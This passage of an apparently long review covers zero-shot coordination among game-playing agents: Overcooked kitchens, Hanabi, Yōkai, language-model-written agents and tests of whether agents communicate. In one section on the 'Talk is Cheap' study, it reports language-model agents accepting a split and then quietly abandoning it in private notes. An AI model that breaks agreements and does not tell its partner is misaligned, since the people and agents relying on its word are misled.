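Self-play training explains much of this. Once the cooks have a code, every delivery succeeds, so the success signal gives the receiver no new information. Agents that never see a failure have no reason to learn how to respond to one. State augmentation puts the cooks in unfamiliar positions, but the partner still uses the familiar code.

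Other-Play gives cooks practice in adapting to a partner's code, because the two cooks' labels match in some training games and clash in others, and the receiver has to find out which. Its cooks got 121 with their own partners in the simple kitchen, about what a pair would score by learning the code from the first dish. This only suggests that they adapted, since nobody has published an analysis of their play. If they did, a tie like the one in the lever game would explain their cross-play score of −3, because separate runs could settle on different but equally good codes. After the first soup, one run might have broccoli keep its meaning, while another might have it mean "same as last time".

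Fictitious Co-Play also gives its agent practice with clashing codes, since its eight training partners come from separate runs. But those partners never change, so the agent learns to adjust to partners that don't adjust back. When two such agents meet, both may change their codes at once and repeatedly fail to match. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population of partners might help, but that alone wouldn't teach an agent when to keep its code fixed.

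They expected off-belief learning to do poorly here too, since the sender has no grounded signal to use, and called for new methods that adapt to a partner during play. Chirra and colleagues have tried another approach in these kitchens, having a language model write the cook's program.

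## Building the agents from language models

Cooking agents trained in separate runs share only the rules of the game. A language model has also learned, from a huge amount of human writing, what objects are for and what people usually mean by an action. Models that different companies build from much the same writing should have learned roughly the same things, so they may share some of this knowledge before they first play together. Zero-shot coordination in its original form ruled out relying on this kind of shared knowledge.

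What two models know helps them only if they draw the same conclusion from it. Two papers from November 2026, which share two authors, give opposing evidence on whether models do this. Hayler and colleagues found that language models often failed with unfamiliar partners in games of only one or two moves. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by newer models outperformed every trained method they were compared with in OvercookedV2.

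### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues gave the models a written description of each game and used them to build two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the moves so far, and names its next move. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program for both players in one pass, without being able to run it. For both kinds, the researchers prompted the model to do well with independently developed partners.

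Each of the nine games isolates one difficulty. One is the pet game, and two others are ten-round versions of it. In Narrow Tunnel, two players must swap ends of a passage that fits only one of them, so one has to give way. In Brittle Bridge, both must cross a five-tile bridge. If they are on it together for more than one turn, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points.

As text agents, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed often in seven of the nine games, even though each played with a copy of itself. In the pet game, Grok averaged −0.75 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5, while a pair that always removes the barrier earns 5. Several models, playing Alice, lit the bulb whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob learned nothing from it. This is possibly because a text agent sees only one animal per game and decides that a light is the natural sign for that animal.

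GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. This happened because it now predicted that the copy would default to the same code, but the copy had no consistent default.

Code agents don't have this problem in self-play, since one program contains both roles. In the pet game, their programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.41 with a program from another run of the same model, and −0.51 with a program from a different model. Many of the programs based their signaling code on an ordering of the options, but the orderings differed. Some took "on" as the first option and "cat" as the first animal, so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant a cat. An alphabetical ordering would put the dog first if the rules were in German, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

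The same habit can help or hurt depending on the payoffs. Hayler and colleagues used two versions of the small card game in which a safe pair of moves earns 8 points and a working code earns 10. In one version, two codes are equally good, and programs from different models still averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. A trained method that can't use the names could average no more than 8. In the original version, only the reverse matching earns 10 every time. Some programs used it and others matched in alphabetical order, so they averaged 6.48.

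In another game, the best lever is worth 1.01 points and a different lever has a big red arrow on it. Either choice would have worked if every player had made it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01-point lever.

The models did much better when a signal resembled its meaning. In Hint-Guess, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from its own hand as a hint. In some games the two cards share a feature, and in others the guesser has to reason by elimination. Text agents built from four models won every game of the three simpler types and 92% of the hardest games. Code agents did badly because they resorted to sorting the cards or counting positions.

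### A written rule against private codes

Designers who can't agree on a code can still agree on a short general instruction that each adds to the prompt, which Hayler and colleagues call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Their hand-written version rules out any policy that relies on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on a division of roles that the players could swap. Other-Play does something similar with relabelling, but here the rule is written in plain English.

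In the pet game, the definition worked completely for text agents. With it, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games didn't achieve this. For code agents from different models, the definition raised the average score from −0.51 to 4.46.

In other games the definition was less useful, and it could make agents too cautious. It kept text agents from learning a code in the ten-round pet game. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's average rose from about −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing, but the share of games counted as failures rose from 14% to 30% because each player now waited for the other to go first. Code agents gained little in most of the other games.

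The researchers also had a language model rewrite the definition repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best in the pet game and Brittle Bridge. Under the best version, agents should prefer "actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It is about a third as long as the hand-written definition and worked better for Grok as a text agent, with modest gains across other models. In principle, this is a better rule because it doesn't ban conventions. Instead, agents consider how much the team loses if the partner reads the action differently, as they do under the break-even rule for the button.

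### Two hours to write a cook

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which combine a language model with software, called a harness, that lets the model edit files and run programs. Each run lasted up to two hours. The model had a GPU, a description of the game and a program template, but no access to the simulator's source code or the internet. It wrote a program for each cook, received the score the two programs earned together, revised them, and logged its reason for each revision. The finished programs then played without further calls to the model.

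The researchers asked each model for the program most likely to do well with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. No model received a score with such a partner, because the researchers paired the programs only after all the runs had finished. Each model had six runs, started in fresh sessions with differently worded prompts.

These are the average cross-play scores between runs of the same model. The first column gives the best trained method in the paper's comparison.

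| Layout | Trained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Test-Time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

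The programs beat the trained agents in every layout. The trained agents' scores are mostly from 2025. A change to what the cooks see has since brought trained agents up to about 132 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but the lowest coding-agent score there is still 42 points higher. The comparison is also uneven because the language models could read the rules, while the networks had to discover them by playing.

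In the simple button kitchen, the programs scored about 135 points, which is what a pair would earn by delivering nine soups and pressing the button once for each. So the programs probably used the button much as the break-even rule recommends for strangers.

The scores in the simple Test-Time kitchen are harder to interpret. Two programs from different runs with unrelated codes should lose about 20 points while the receiver finds out which code the sender uses. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with programs from other runs, and Claude Opus 5's scored 172 and 168. These losses are so small that most pairs probably started with compatible codes and had little to learn, though Chirra and colleagues take the scores as evidence that the programs adapt to each other during play. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs lost 25 points, about what programs should lose when they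 have to adapt to an unknown code.

The generated programs show a likely source of the agreement. One program by Claude Fable 5.1 puts a marker on the top counter for the first recipe, and a comment in one by GPT-6 Astra describes starting with a "spatially aligned code". In this kitchen the two ingredients stand at the top and bottom of the receiver's room, so a marker level with an ingredient easily points to it. This code still works if the ingredients are relabelled, but so does the opposite rule of placing the marker level with the other ingredient. The rules of the task don't favour the first code over the second, but a model that has learned how people point at things would choose the first.

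### What the programs do

The researchers published excerpts from the programs, which makes it possible to read a strategy directly instead of guessing it from scores.

In a GPT-6 Astra program for the simple button kitchen, the informed cook presses the button when the pot is empty and a new batch is due, or when its partner puts in the wrong ingredient. It doesn't press while the display is lit, or when too little time remains to finish another soup. It adjusts its timing to its estimate of how quickly its partner adds ingredients. If repeated presses bring no response, it doubles the wait between them.

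The other cook remembers the recipe after the display goes dark. If a new display shows that the cook is carrying the wrong ingredient, the cook sets the ingredient down on a counter, and it stores a wrong soup instead of delivering it. If no display ever lights up, the cook eventually stops waiting and makes the two soups in turn.

The ring program begins with a signal that doesn't lose any points. Its informed cook holds up the ingredient that the order needs, next to the dispenser. If the cook sees no sign of work for 40 steps, it goes to a button instead.

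The programs for Demo Cook depend on implicit communication. In the wide kitchen, one of GPT-6 Astra's cooks infers the recipe from the ingredient its partner is carrying. When the pot holds two ingredients and the partner is bringing a third, this cook waits instead of fetching a fourth, but it stops waiting if the pot hasn't changed after six steps. In the simple kitchen, Claude Opus 5's informed cook doesn't add its first ingredient while a delivery might still change the order, because its partner will copy whatever it puts in.

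A Claude Fable 5.1 program for the wide Test-Time kitchen estimates its partner's signalling code. As the receiver, it keeps a weight for each of 17 readings of the sender's behaviour. In one reading the sender's position carries the message, in another the direction it faces does, and in a third its behaviour means nothing. Only a correct delivery changes the recipe, so if the signal changes straight after a delivery, that soup was probably right. The program then multiplies the weight of each reading inconsistent with that soup by 0.05. A receiver could use the same Bayesian learning from feedback, with fewer candidate codes, to decode broccoli on the wall.

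Its sender never changes its rule, so only the receiver learns. In a GPT-6 Astra program for the simple kitchen, both cooks adjust. The sender places a marker, watches which ingredient its partner puts in the pot, and remembers the pairing. It prefers markers that have worked. If the partner later responds to the same marker with the other ingredient, the sender discards everything it has learned about its partner's code and starts again.

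The receiver in this program can also take corrections. If the marker changes after cooking has started, and stays changed, it can't be signaling a new order, because no delivery has happened since. The receiver concludes that it is making the wrong soup, revises the marker's meaning, and puts the dish aside for later.

Some programs guard against both cooks changing their codes at once. One sender by Claude Fable 5.1 switches codes only if the pot has stayed empty for 20 steps or the partner has started the wrong soup, and at most four times per episode. Another Fable program can work without the code. A receiver that has soup ready but no usable signal leaves an empty plate on the shared counter, so that the sender, who can see the order, can serve the right soup and hand it back.

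The logs show that Claude Fable 5.1 prepared for partners it would never meet by writing substitutes that used other codes. Some of them couldn't read its two-marker signal, so it added the rule for switching. It then checked that partners working at half speed didn't trigger a switch by mistake, and recorded that one alternative code still didn't work with its program.

### Why the two papers disagree

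The main difference is probably the models. Hayler and colleagues' code agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, all older than the four in the table of kitchen results. To separate the effect of the model from that of the two hours, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write their kitchen, Hanabi and Yōkai programs in a single pass, as in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass programs still beat the best trained method in nine of ten settings.

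Revised programs also did better in cross-play than single-pass ones in 25 of 30 comparisons. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 88 to 174 points and GPT-6 Astra from 151 to 191. In the simple button kitchen, both models had already scored at least 130 in a single pass, so they had little room to improve.

Newer models are not better at everything here. Hayler and colleagues also tested three of them as text agents playing Alice. How often they removed the barrier depended on how much reasoning the researchers allowed:

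| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely paid for the grounded signal in the pet game, yet its single-pass programs for the button kitchen scored exactly 130 in every pairing, which is what nine soups and ten presses would earn. Three differences between the games could explain this. The fee is half the prize in the pet game and a quarter of it in the kitchen. The pet game also offers a free signal that looks made for communication, while a cook would have to improvise one using broccoli. Finally, a player in the pet game gets no second chance, while a cook has 400 steps to notice a misunderstanding. Testing the newer coding agents on the nine small games with time to revise would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

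The objective in the prompt also has a large effect. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise only self-play scores, the stronger models wrote programs with more specialised codes and a wider gap between self-play and cross-play. Since a capable model can write either kind of program, a designer has to ask for programs that work with unfamiliar partners.

Weaker models lag mainly when they have to develop a code during play. Five of them (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored between 82 and 130 in the simple button kitchen, and all beat the trained methods there. In the simple Test-Time kitchen they scored between 8 and 95.

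### New kitchens and a card game

Chirra and colleagues designed two more kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have read about. In cross-play, programs from four strong models scored between 45 and 69 in the first and between 59 and 77 in the second, while self-play networks scored 31 and 36. With their own partners, the networks reached 90 in Block Grid, where the best program reached 76. The programs' advantage in cross-play came from ordinary teamwork as much as from signals. One program, for example, subtracts the ingredients its partner is holding from what the pot still needs, and steps aside when the partner is carrying a finished dish.

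Yōkai, the game of sorting face-down cards by colour, depends much more on inference. On each turn a player looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. The players win by getting every colour into a connected group, and neither sees the colours that the other has seen. Ordinary self-play agents in the nine-card version scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 with strangers, and high-entropy training raised the second figure only to 4.1. These are the cross-play scores for coding agents, next to the best trained method in each version:

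| Version | Trained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The two strongest models also beat pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 over 25 games in the version with imperfect memory. In the first version, GPT-5.6 Sol only matched the best trained method. The trained agents scored zero in the other two versions because they never learned to play, even with their own partners, so those scores reflect the difficulty of learning the game more than coordination.

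In Yōkai, a GPT-6 Astra program uses its partner's moves as evidence about card colours. If the partner puts two cards together after looking at both, the program raises its belief that their colours match. It uses this belief to plan moves but never lets it overwrite a colour it has seen itself. When choosing which cards to look at next, it favours those moved recently. It ends the game only when evidence that doesn't depend on the partner's intentions confirms every group.

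### Hanabi with written conventions

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the Level 1 rules of the H-Group set, with worked examples. They tested the resulting programs with a community-made bot that follows those rules and with two bots trained on records of human games.

| Two-player agent | Cross-play | With the H-Group bot | With the human-data bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
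| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no written rules | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written rules | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Network trained towards a Fable program | 23.98 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

With the rules, Claude Fable 5.1's score with the H-Group bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The other three models also improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.42 to 18.54. With the human-data bots, Fable and Claude Opus 5 each scored about a point lower with the rules, while the two OpenAI models gained a little. A convention is useful with partners who follow it, and not everyone on the site that supplied the human data follows the H-Group rules.

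Such rules take some care to program because one hint can have several meanings. When a hint might mean "play this" or "don't discard this", GPT-6 Astra's program keeps both possibilities open. If the inferences it attributes to its partner contradict the cards it can see in the partner's hand, it falls back on the literal content of the hints. A Claude Fable 5.1 program written without the rules has a similar safeguard. It gives less weight to its interpretation of hints after one card it inferred was playable turns out not to be, and drops that interpretation after two, but keeps using the literal content.

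Even so, the programs scored well below trained networks with their own kind. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of beliefs over a long game, which a network with memory learns from billions of moves. They therefore combined the two. They trained a network by high-entropy self-play and added a term that pulls it towards the program's choices:

L(θ) = L_SP(θ) − λ · E[log π_θ(a_code | τ)]

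L_SP is the usual self-play loss, a_code is the move the program would make after history τ, and λ, set to 0.2, controls how strongly training favors that move. The loss increases when the network gives that move a low probability, but the network can still learn to choose a different move if the reward is high enough. Taking the code from a written text settles which of several equally good codes to use. The resulting agents scored about as well as the best trained ones in cross-play, and they scored higher with the H-Group bot than the bot does with itself.

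The written rules also led the programs to use the finesse, a move that trained agents almost never find. One player hints at a card that isn't playable yet, and the next player infers that their own newest card is the missing one and plays it. In three-player games, when a turn allowed a simple finesse, GPT-6 Astra's programs started one 0.35% of the time without the rules and 43% of the time with them. With the rules, the whole sequence succeeded in 32% of those turns. Fewer than one turn in 200 allows a finesse, so the move adds little to the score, but the result shows that a text can teach an agent to rely on what its partner will infer.

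### What the models already knew

The models may have done well in all of these studies because they had read about the benchmarks. Chirra and colleagues tested this by questioning the models about the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six OvercookedV2 layouts, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol named none. No model could redraw a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra also scored zero on describing each layout's coordination problem and how to solve it, yet its programs beat every trained method on OvercookedV2.

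This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra, at least, had not memorised solutions, and the results from the two new kitchens support that conclusion. The evidence doesn't rule out help from more general knowledge. A model that can't answer a question about a benchmark may still use what it learned from similar material, and the task description already included the rules and the fact that its partner would be a stranger. The researchers leave open how much of the models' performance came from what they had read.

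The models' prior knowledge is easy to see in Hanabi. The four models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the H-Group rules and 42% to 75% on worked examples. This knowledge probably explains why Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the H-Group bot before anyone gave it the rules, while networks trained from scratch scored about 5.

A related objection applies to the kitchen results. Cross-play between six runs of one model pairs programs written by the same model, and rewording the prompt changes little about how that model writes them. Chirra and colleagues therefore also paired programs from different models. These pairs still beat the best trained method's cross-play score throughout OvercookedV2 and Yōkai, and the strongest pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. But these models were trained on much of the same text, so they may share habits that a partner without that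 training lacks.

Whether that matters depends on the partner. People also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean, so a program that marks the counter level with the onions may suit a person better than one with no knowledge of pointing. In the kitchens and in Yōkai, the researchers paired the programs only with programs written by other language models, and no person played with them in any of the games. They warn that their results, all from simulated games, don't show that the agents would be safe or effective with people in the real world.

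### Agents that can talk

None of these programs talks to its partner. If the informed cook could tell its partner "onion soup", both would know what the words mean, and they wouldn't need the button or the broccoli. That would work only if the sender told the truth and the receiver remembered the message and acted on it. Experiments with agents that can talk show that language models don't reliably do this.

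Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each model had private projects that needed particular combinations of these resources. In each of four rounds, each model could send up to five messages before both placed orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned a point. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so poor results with a partner couldn't come from weak arithmetic.

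Pairs of models earned much more joint reward when they exchanged messages. When the two models' goals conflicted most, pairs without messages earned 18% of the best possible joint reward, and pairs with messages earned 63%. When their goals were fully compatible, the figures were 57% and 87%. Even then, pairs with messages reached the best joint result in only 70% of rounds.

One cause was that agents abandoned their own agreements. A language model acting as a judge found this in 42% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much. In some of those rounds, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new order in its private notes without mentioning the proposal. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact share is uncertain. The agents also earned separate rewards, so some may have broken agreements out of self-interest rather than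 forgetfulness.

To test whether missing information was the problem, Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects from the start, using one pair of models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Excess orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't improve. After a suboptimal round, pairs repeated the same orders 47% of the time, up from 23%. The agents had all the information a grounded signal could have given them but still didn't turn it into a good joint plan. All three models in the study were small or older, and there were no human pairs for comparison.

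Messages can also mislead a partner without anyone intending it. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested two simulated household robots that each saw only their own surroundings. Sending a message used up a robot's turn in one condition but not in another. When a Claude Sonnet model controlled the robots, they completed 71% of tasks without messages, 53% when messages used up a turn, and 41% when messages didn't. Talking nearly eliminated cases where both robots did the same thing to the same object, so they looked better coordinated even though they completed fewer tasks.

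Between 60% and 69% of the objects the robots mentioned were ones neither had seen. The listener added these objects to its picture of the house, and the two robots' pictures became less alike. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded those mentions, dialogue had made the pictures more alike in every condition.

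## Testing whether the agents communicate, and by what means

A tester judging a pair of agents can start with cross-play scores, which narrow down the possible faults, and then change the signals to see how the receiver responds. Scores alone aren't enough, and appearances are unreliable, as the household robots showed.

### Reading the cross-play matrix

The tester trains the same method *n* times from different random starting points and lets every sender play with every receiver. The scores form a *cross-play matrix*, a larger version of the table for runs A and B, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores elsewhere.

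Methods with similar averages can fail for different reasons, so the tester should also look at individual cells and replay games from the worst ones.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High on the diagonal, elsewhere a split between high scores and heavy losses | Incompatible codes | List the signal each sender uses for each recipe. The high-scoring pairings should be those whose codes match. |
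| High on the diagonal, elsewhere near zero, with cooks that stall | Unfamiliar situations | Train again from varied starting states or with a random sender. The gap should shrink. |
| About equal everywhere, and low | Training suppressed the signals | Compare with a blind team and an informed team. The scores should be close to the blind team's. |
| One run low in its whole row and column, including the diagonal | Poor training | Train that run for longer. |

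If the informed team also scores badly, the agents haven't learned to cook, and the tester can't conclude anything about signals.

Clashing codes and unfamiliar situations both produce a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but the spread of the cross-play scores helps to tell them apart. In the simple kitchen with a button, the self-play cooks that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged −55 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 124. If a third of the pairings had scored 154, the usual self-play score, and the rest had scored −154 by delivering wrong soups, the average would be −51 and the standard deviation 145, close to the published figures. In the ring kitchen, the Other-Play cooks scored 121 with their own partners but averaged −9 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of only 21. Nearly all of their cross-play pairings scored close to zero, which two clashing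 codes would not produce.

The score distinguishes the two failures because a wrong soup loses 20 points, while a pair of agents that stalls scores 0. In a kitchen without that penalty, both failures score 0, and only replays can show which one occurred.

Codes also leave a regular pattern in the scores. If the runs have settled on two codes and the tester sorts them by code, the matrix splits into blocks, with high scores where the codes match and losses where they don't. Two receivers that both do well with one sender must share a code, so every other sender should do well with both or badly with both. Gaps in experience cause less regular failures. In the Button Game, a receiver could be right about one unfamiliar bulb and wrong about the next.

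A few runs are not enough to test the method, because they may all end up with the same code by chance and make the method look perfect. If two codes are equally likely, all *n* runs end up with the same one with probability 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 4 for three runs and 1 in 512 for ten.

Weak runs also distort the average. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained eight runs of each version of a method, and three runs of one version were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of those three appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. Pairings that share a run aren't independent, so error bars that treat all 28 as independent are too narrow. Wolski and colleagues calculated theirs from pairings in which each run appears only once.

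### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Runs of the same method share program code, network design and a way of presenting the game to the agent, so they can agree with one another because of something that an agent from outside the method lacks. In the game with the red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro would each score almost perfectly in cross-play between their own runs but fail when paired with each other.

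Different designers might implement Other-Play differently, so Wolski and colleagues measured how much the programming details matter. They built 22 versions for the card game Yōkai, varying details such as network type, learning rate schedule and the method for setting starting weights. They dropped the 11 versions whose self-play scores averaged below 5. Among the rest, runs of the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and runs of different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the error.

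This is reassuring for designers who agree on a method and write their own programs. But it covers one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions. Wolski and colleagues also didn't vary how the agents see the game, although that probably made a large difference in the simple Demo Cook kitchen.

The test also can't cover partners that use another method. Off-belief agents, for example, did well in Hanabi with agents from other training runs of the same method, but badly with the H-Group bot. Testers therefore need some partners that use other methods, and simple ones are easy to write for the kitchen. One hand-written sender could put out broccoli to signal onion soup, another could use it to signal tomato soup, and a third could signal only by pressing the button. Agents that will work with people should also be tested with people.

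### Signalling and listening

A pair can earn points without communicating, for example when the receiver makes the two soups in turn. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions that can't be told apart from the score alone. *Positive signalling* means that what an agent sends depends on what it has observed or is about to do. *Positive listening* means that another agent behaves differently because of what it receives.

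One experiment showed that agents can learn to signal their own actions without learning to respond to the signals they receive. Two agents played a game whose payoffs changed every round, and they could exchange free messages before moving. After training, an agent's message predicted its own next move. On a measure of this relationship, the agents' messages scored 0.202 in the smallest games, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

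The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The measure was 0.198, and the agents earned the same reward, so the messages had never had any effect. An agent's messages matched its moves because the same layers of its network produced both. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the measure fell to 0.028.

The agents rarely listened to each other. When Lowe and colleagues varied only the message, the receiving agent's choice barely changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

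Implicit communication makes the signalling test even easier to pass, because a competent cook's actions depend on the recipe whether or not anyone is watching. It puts onions in the pot for onion soup, for example. The test can still rule out communication. The tester copies one moment of a game, changes only the recipe, and runs the sender from both copies. If the sender behaves the same way in both, the receiver can't learn the recipe from its actions.

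Grupen tried to measure how much information two pursuers pass to each other through movement as they chase an evader, using the statistical dependence between one pursuer's behaviour and the other's next action. The measure reached 0.375 bits per step for his best-trained pursuers, and it rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader and had to cooperate more closely. But both pursuers also see the evader, so their moves could be related without either reading the other. Such measures can also miss real communication. Lowe and colleagues describe a listener that always picks the best reply to a truthful message. If the payoffs are random, the listener picks each move equally often overall, and a measure that averages over all rounds comes out at zero.

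*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) derives the most information that a controller's actions could carry to an observer who sees only their effects. This limit is the mutual information between the action and its visible result, given the current state. A cook with six actions that all had visibly different results could send up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per step. Identifying one of two recipes takes only one bit, so when a receiver doesn't learn the recipe, limited capacity is usually not the cause.

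### Swapping the signal

Lowe and colleagues warn against testing whether trained agents listen by removing the signal and seeing whether the score falls. A neural network can fail on an unfamiliar input even if the signal never gave it any information. For example, a cook that always saw something on the wall in training might stop moving when the wall is bare. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one team with the signal and another without it, or by replacing the signal with another one that the receiver already knows.

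Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used replacement to test language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They gave the receiver either no message, the sender's message about the current question, or the sender's message about a different question. On 100 school maths problems, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was 1 percentage point less accurate with the current message than with no message, and 6.17 points less accurate with a message about a different question. Accuracy was therefore 5.17 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, so the channel did affect the receiver, even though it did not improve on sending no message.

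On a harder set of maths problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points. When the message was about a different question, 8.33 points of that gain remained, so more than half of the gain didn't come from the sender's work on the current question.

In the kitchen, the tester can pause a game and swap the sender's signal for the one it uses for the other recipe, while the true order and everything else stay the same. The receiver's listening is then

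L = P(makes onion soup | signal for onion) − P(makes onion soup | signal for tomato)

A receiver that follows the sender's code has L = 1, one that ignores the signal has L = 0, and one that uses the opposite code has L = −1. When the partner comes from another run, L distinguishes clashing codes (near −1) from signals the receiver never learned to read (near 0). In a simulator, the tester can do the same swap on the lit display by making it show the wrong soup.

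Ingredients in the pot are harder to test as signals, because changing an onion to a tomato changes the soup as well as the information. The tester can instead change what the receiver observes without changing the pot. Grupen did something similar with agents that had to base their decisions on human-readable estimates, such as where a teammate is and which way it faces. Overwriting the estimates about the teammate lowered the scores of agents that coordinated, which distinguished them from agents working independently.

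To find out which kind of signal a receiver depends on, the tester can change the sender. The table gives what to expect from a receiver that has learned to read all three signals from its training partner:

| Signal | Competent sender from another run | Sender that acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Lit display | Right | Right |
| Ingredient in the pot | Mostly right | No better than guessing |
| Broccoli on the wall | Depends on the sender's code | No better than guessing |

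### The convention gap

Hanabi allows a more exact test, because the literal content of the hints fixes the probability that a card will fail when played. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) uses a *literal observer* that counts every hand consistent with the hints and the visible cards, and ignores why the partner gave the hints.

In one example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and numbered between 2 and 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, and three of those (one red 2 and two blue 4s) are playable. The literal observer therefore gives the card a 5/8 chance of failing.

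The *convention gap* is the average predicted chance of failure minus the actual failure rate. With N plays, predicted chances pᵢ, and yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

If five plays have predicted chances of failure of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4. If one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 0.2 and the gap is 20 percentage points.

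Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content of the hints. Under these conditions, every deal that fits the record is equally likely to have produced it, so the literal observer's predictions are correct on average. In a simulation of 2.06 million plays that met the conditions, the average gap was −0.01 points. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero average gap means that the partner's choices carried information beyond the literal content of the hints.

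Fukushima and Puphal put off-belief agents and people on this scale. The human data come from 425 games on an online Hanabi site.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

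The higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal reading, but they fail less often than level 1. The gap does not measure skill, since level 5 averages 24.16 points a game and the human pairs averaged 18.52.

A positive gap is evidence of signalling but doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner that just tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a gap. In a simulation, a receiver with the fixed rule "play the card the hint touched" reached 15.5 points with such a partner. The cards people chose are better evidence that they were listening. The cards they played failed 5.3% of the time, while the card in their hand that looked safest to the literal observer on the same turns would have failed 15.6% of the time.

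The gap also depends on both players. In an older study, people played each game with one of three bots, picked at random. The cards they chose had predicted failure rates of around 40% with all three. With a bot that reasons about what its hints will make a person do, and about what the person's hints mean, people failed 14.4% of the time and the gap was 24.1 points. With a bot that just gives informative hints, they failed 34.4% of the time and the gap was 6.2 points. Two people made more than half of the plays, but leaving them out barely changed the difference.

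A gap of zero is the hardest result to interpret. A player that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner's hints are. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel. A level-1 agent playing with a level-5 partner had a gap of 0.1 points overall, but −19.5 on cards that no hint had touched and +2.5 on cards touched once. A tester should split the plays by situation before concluding that no information passed between the agents.

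### Hints about a different card

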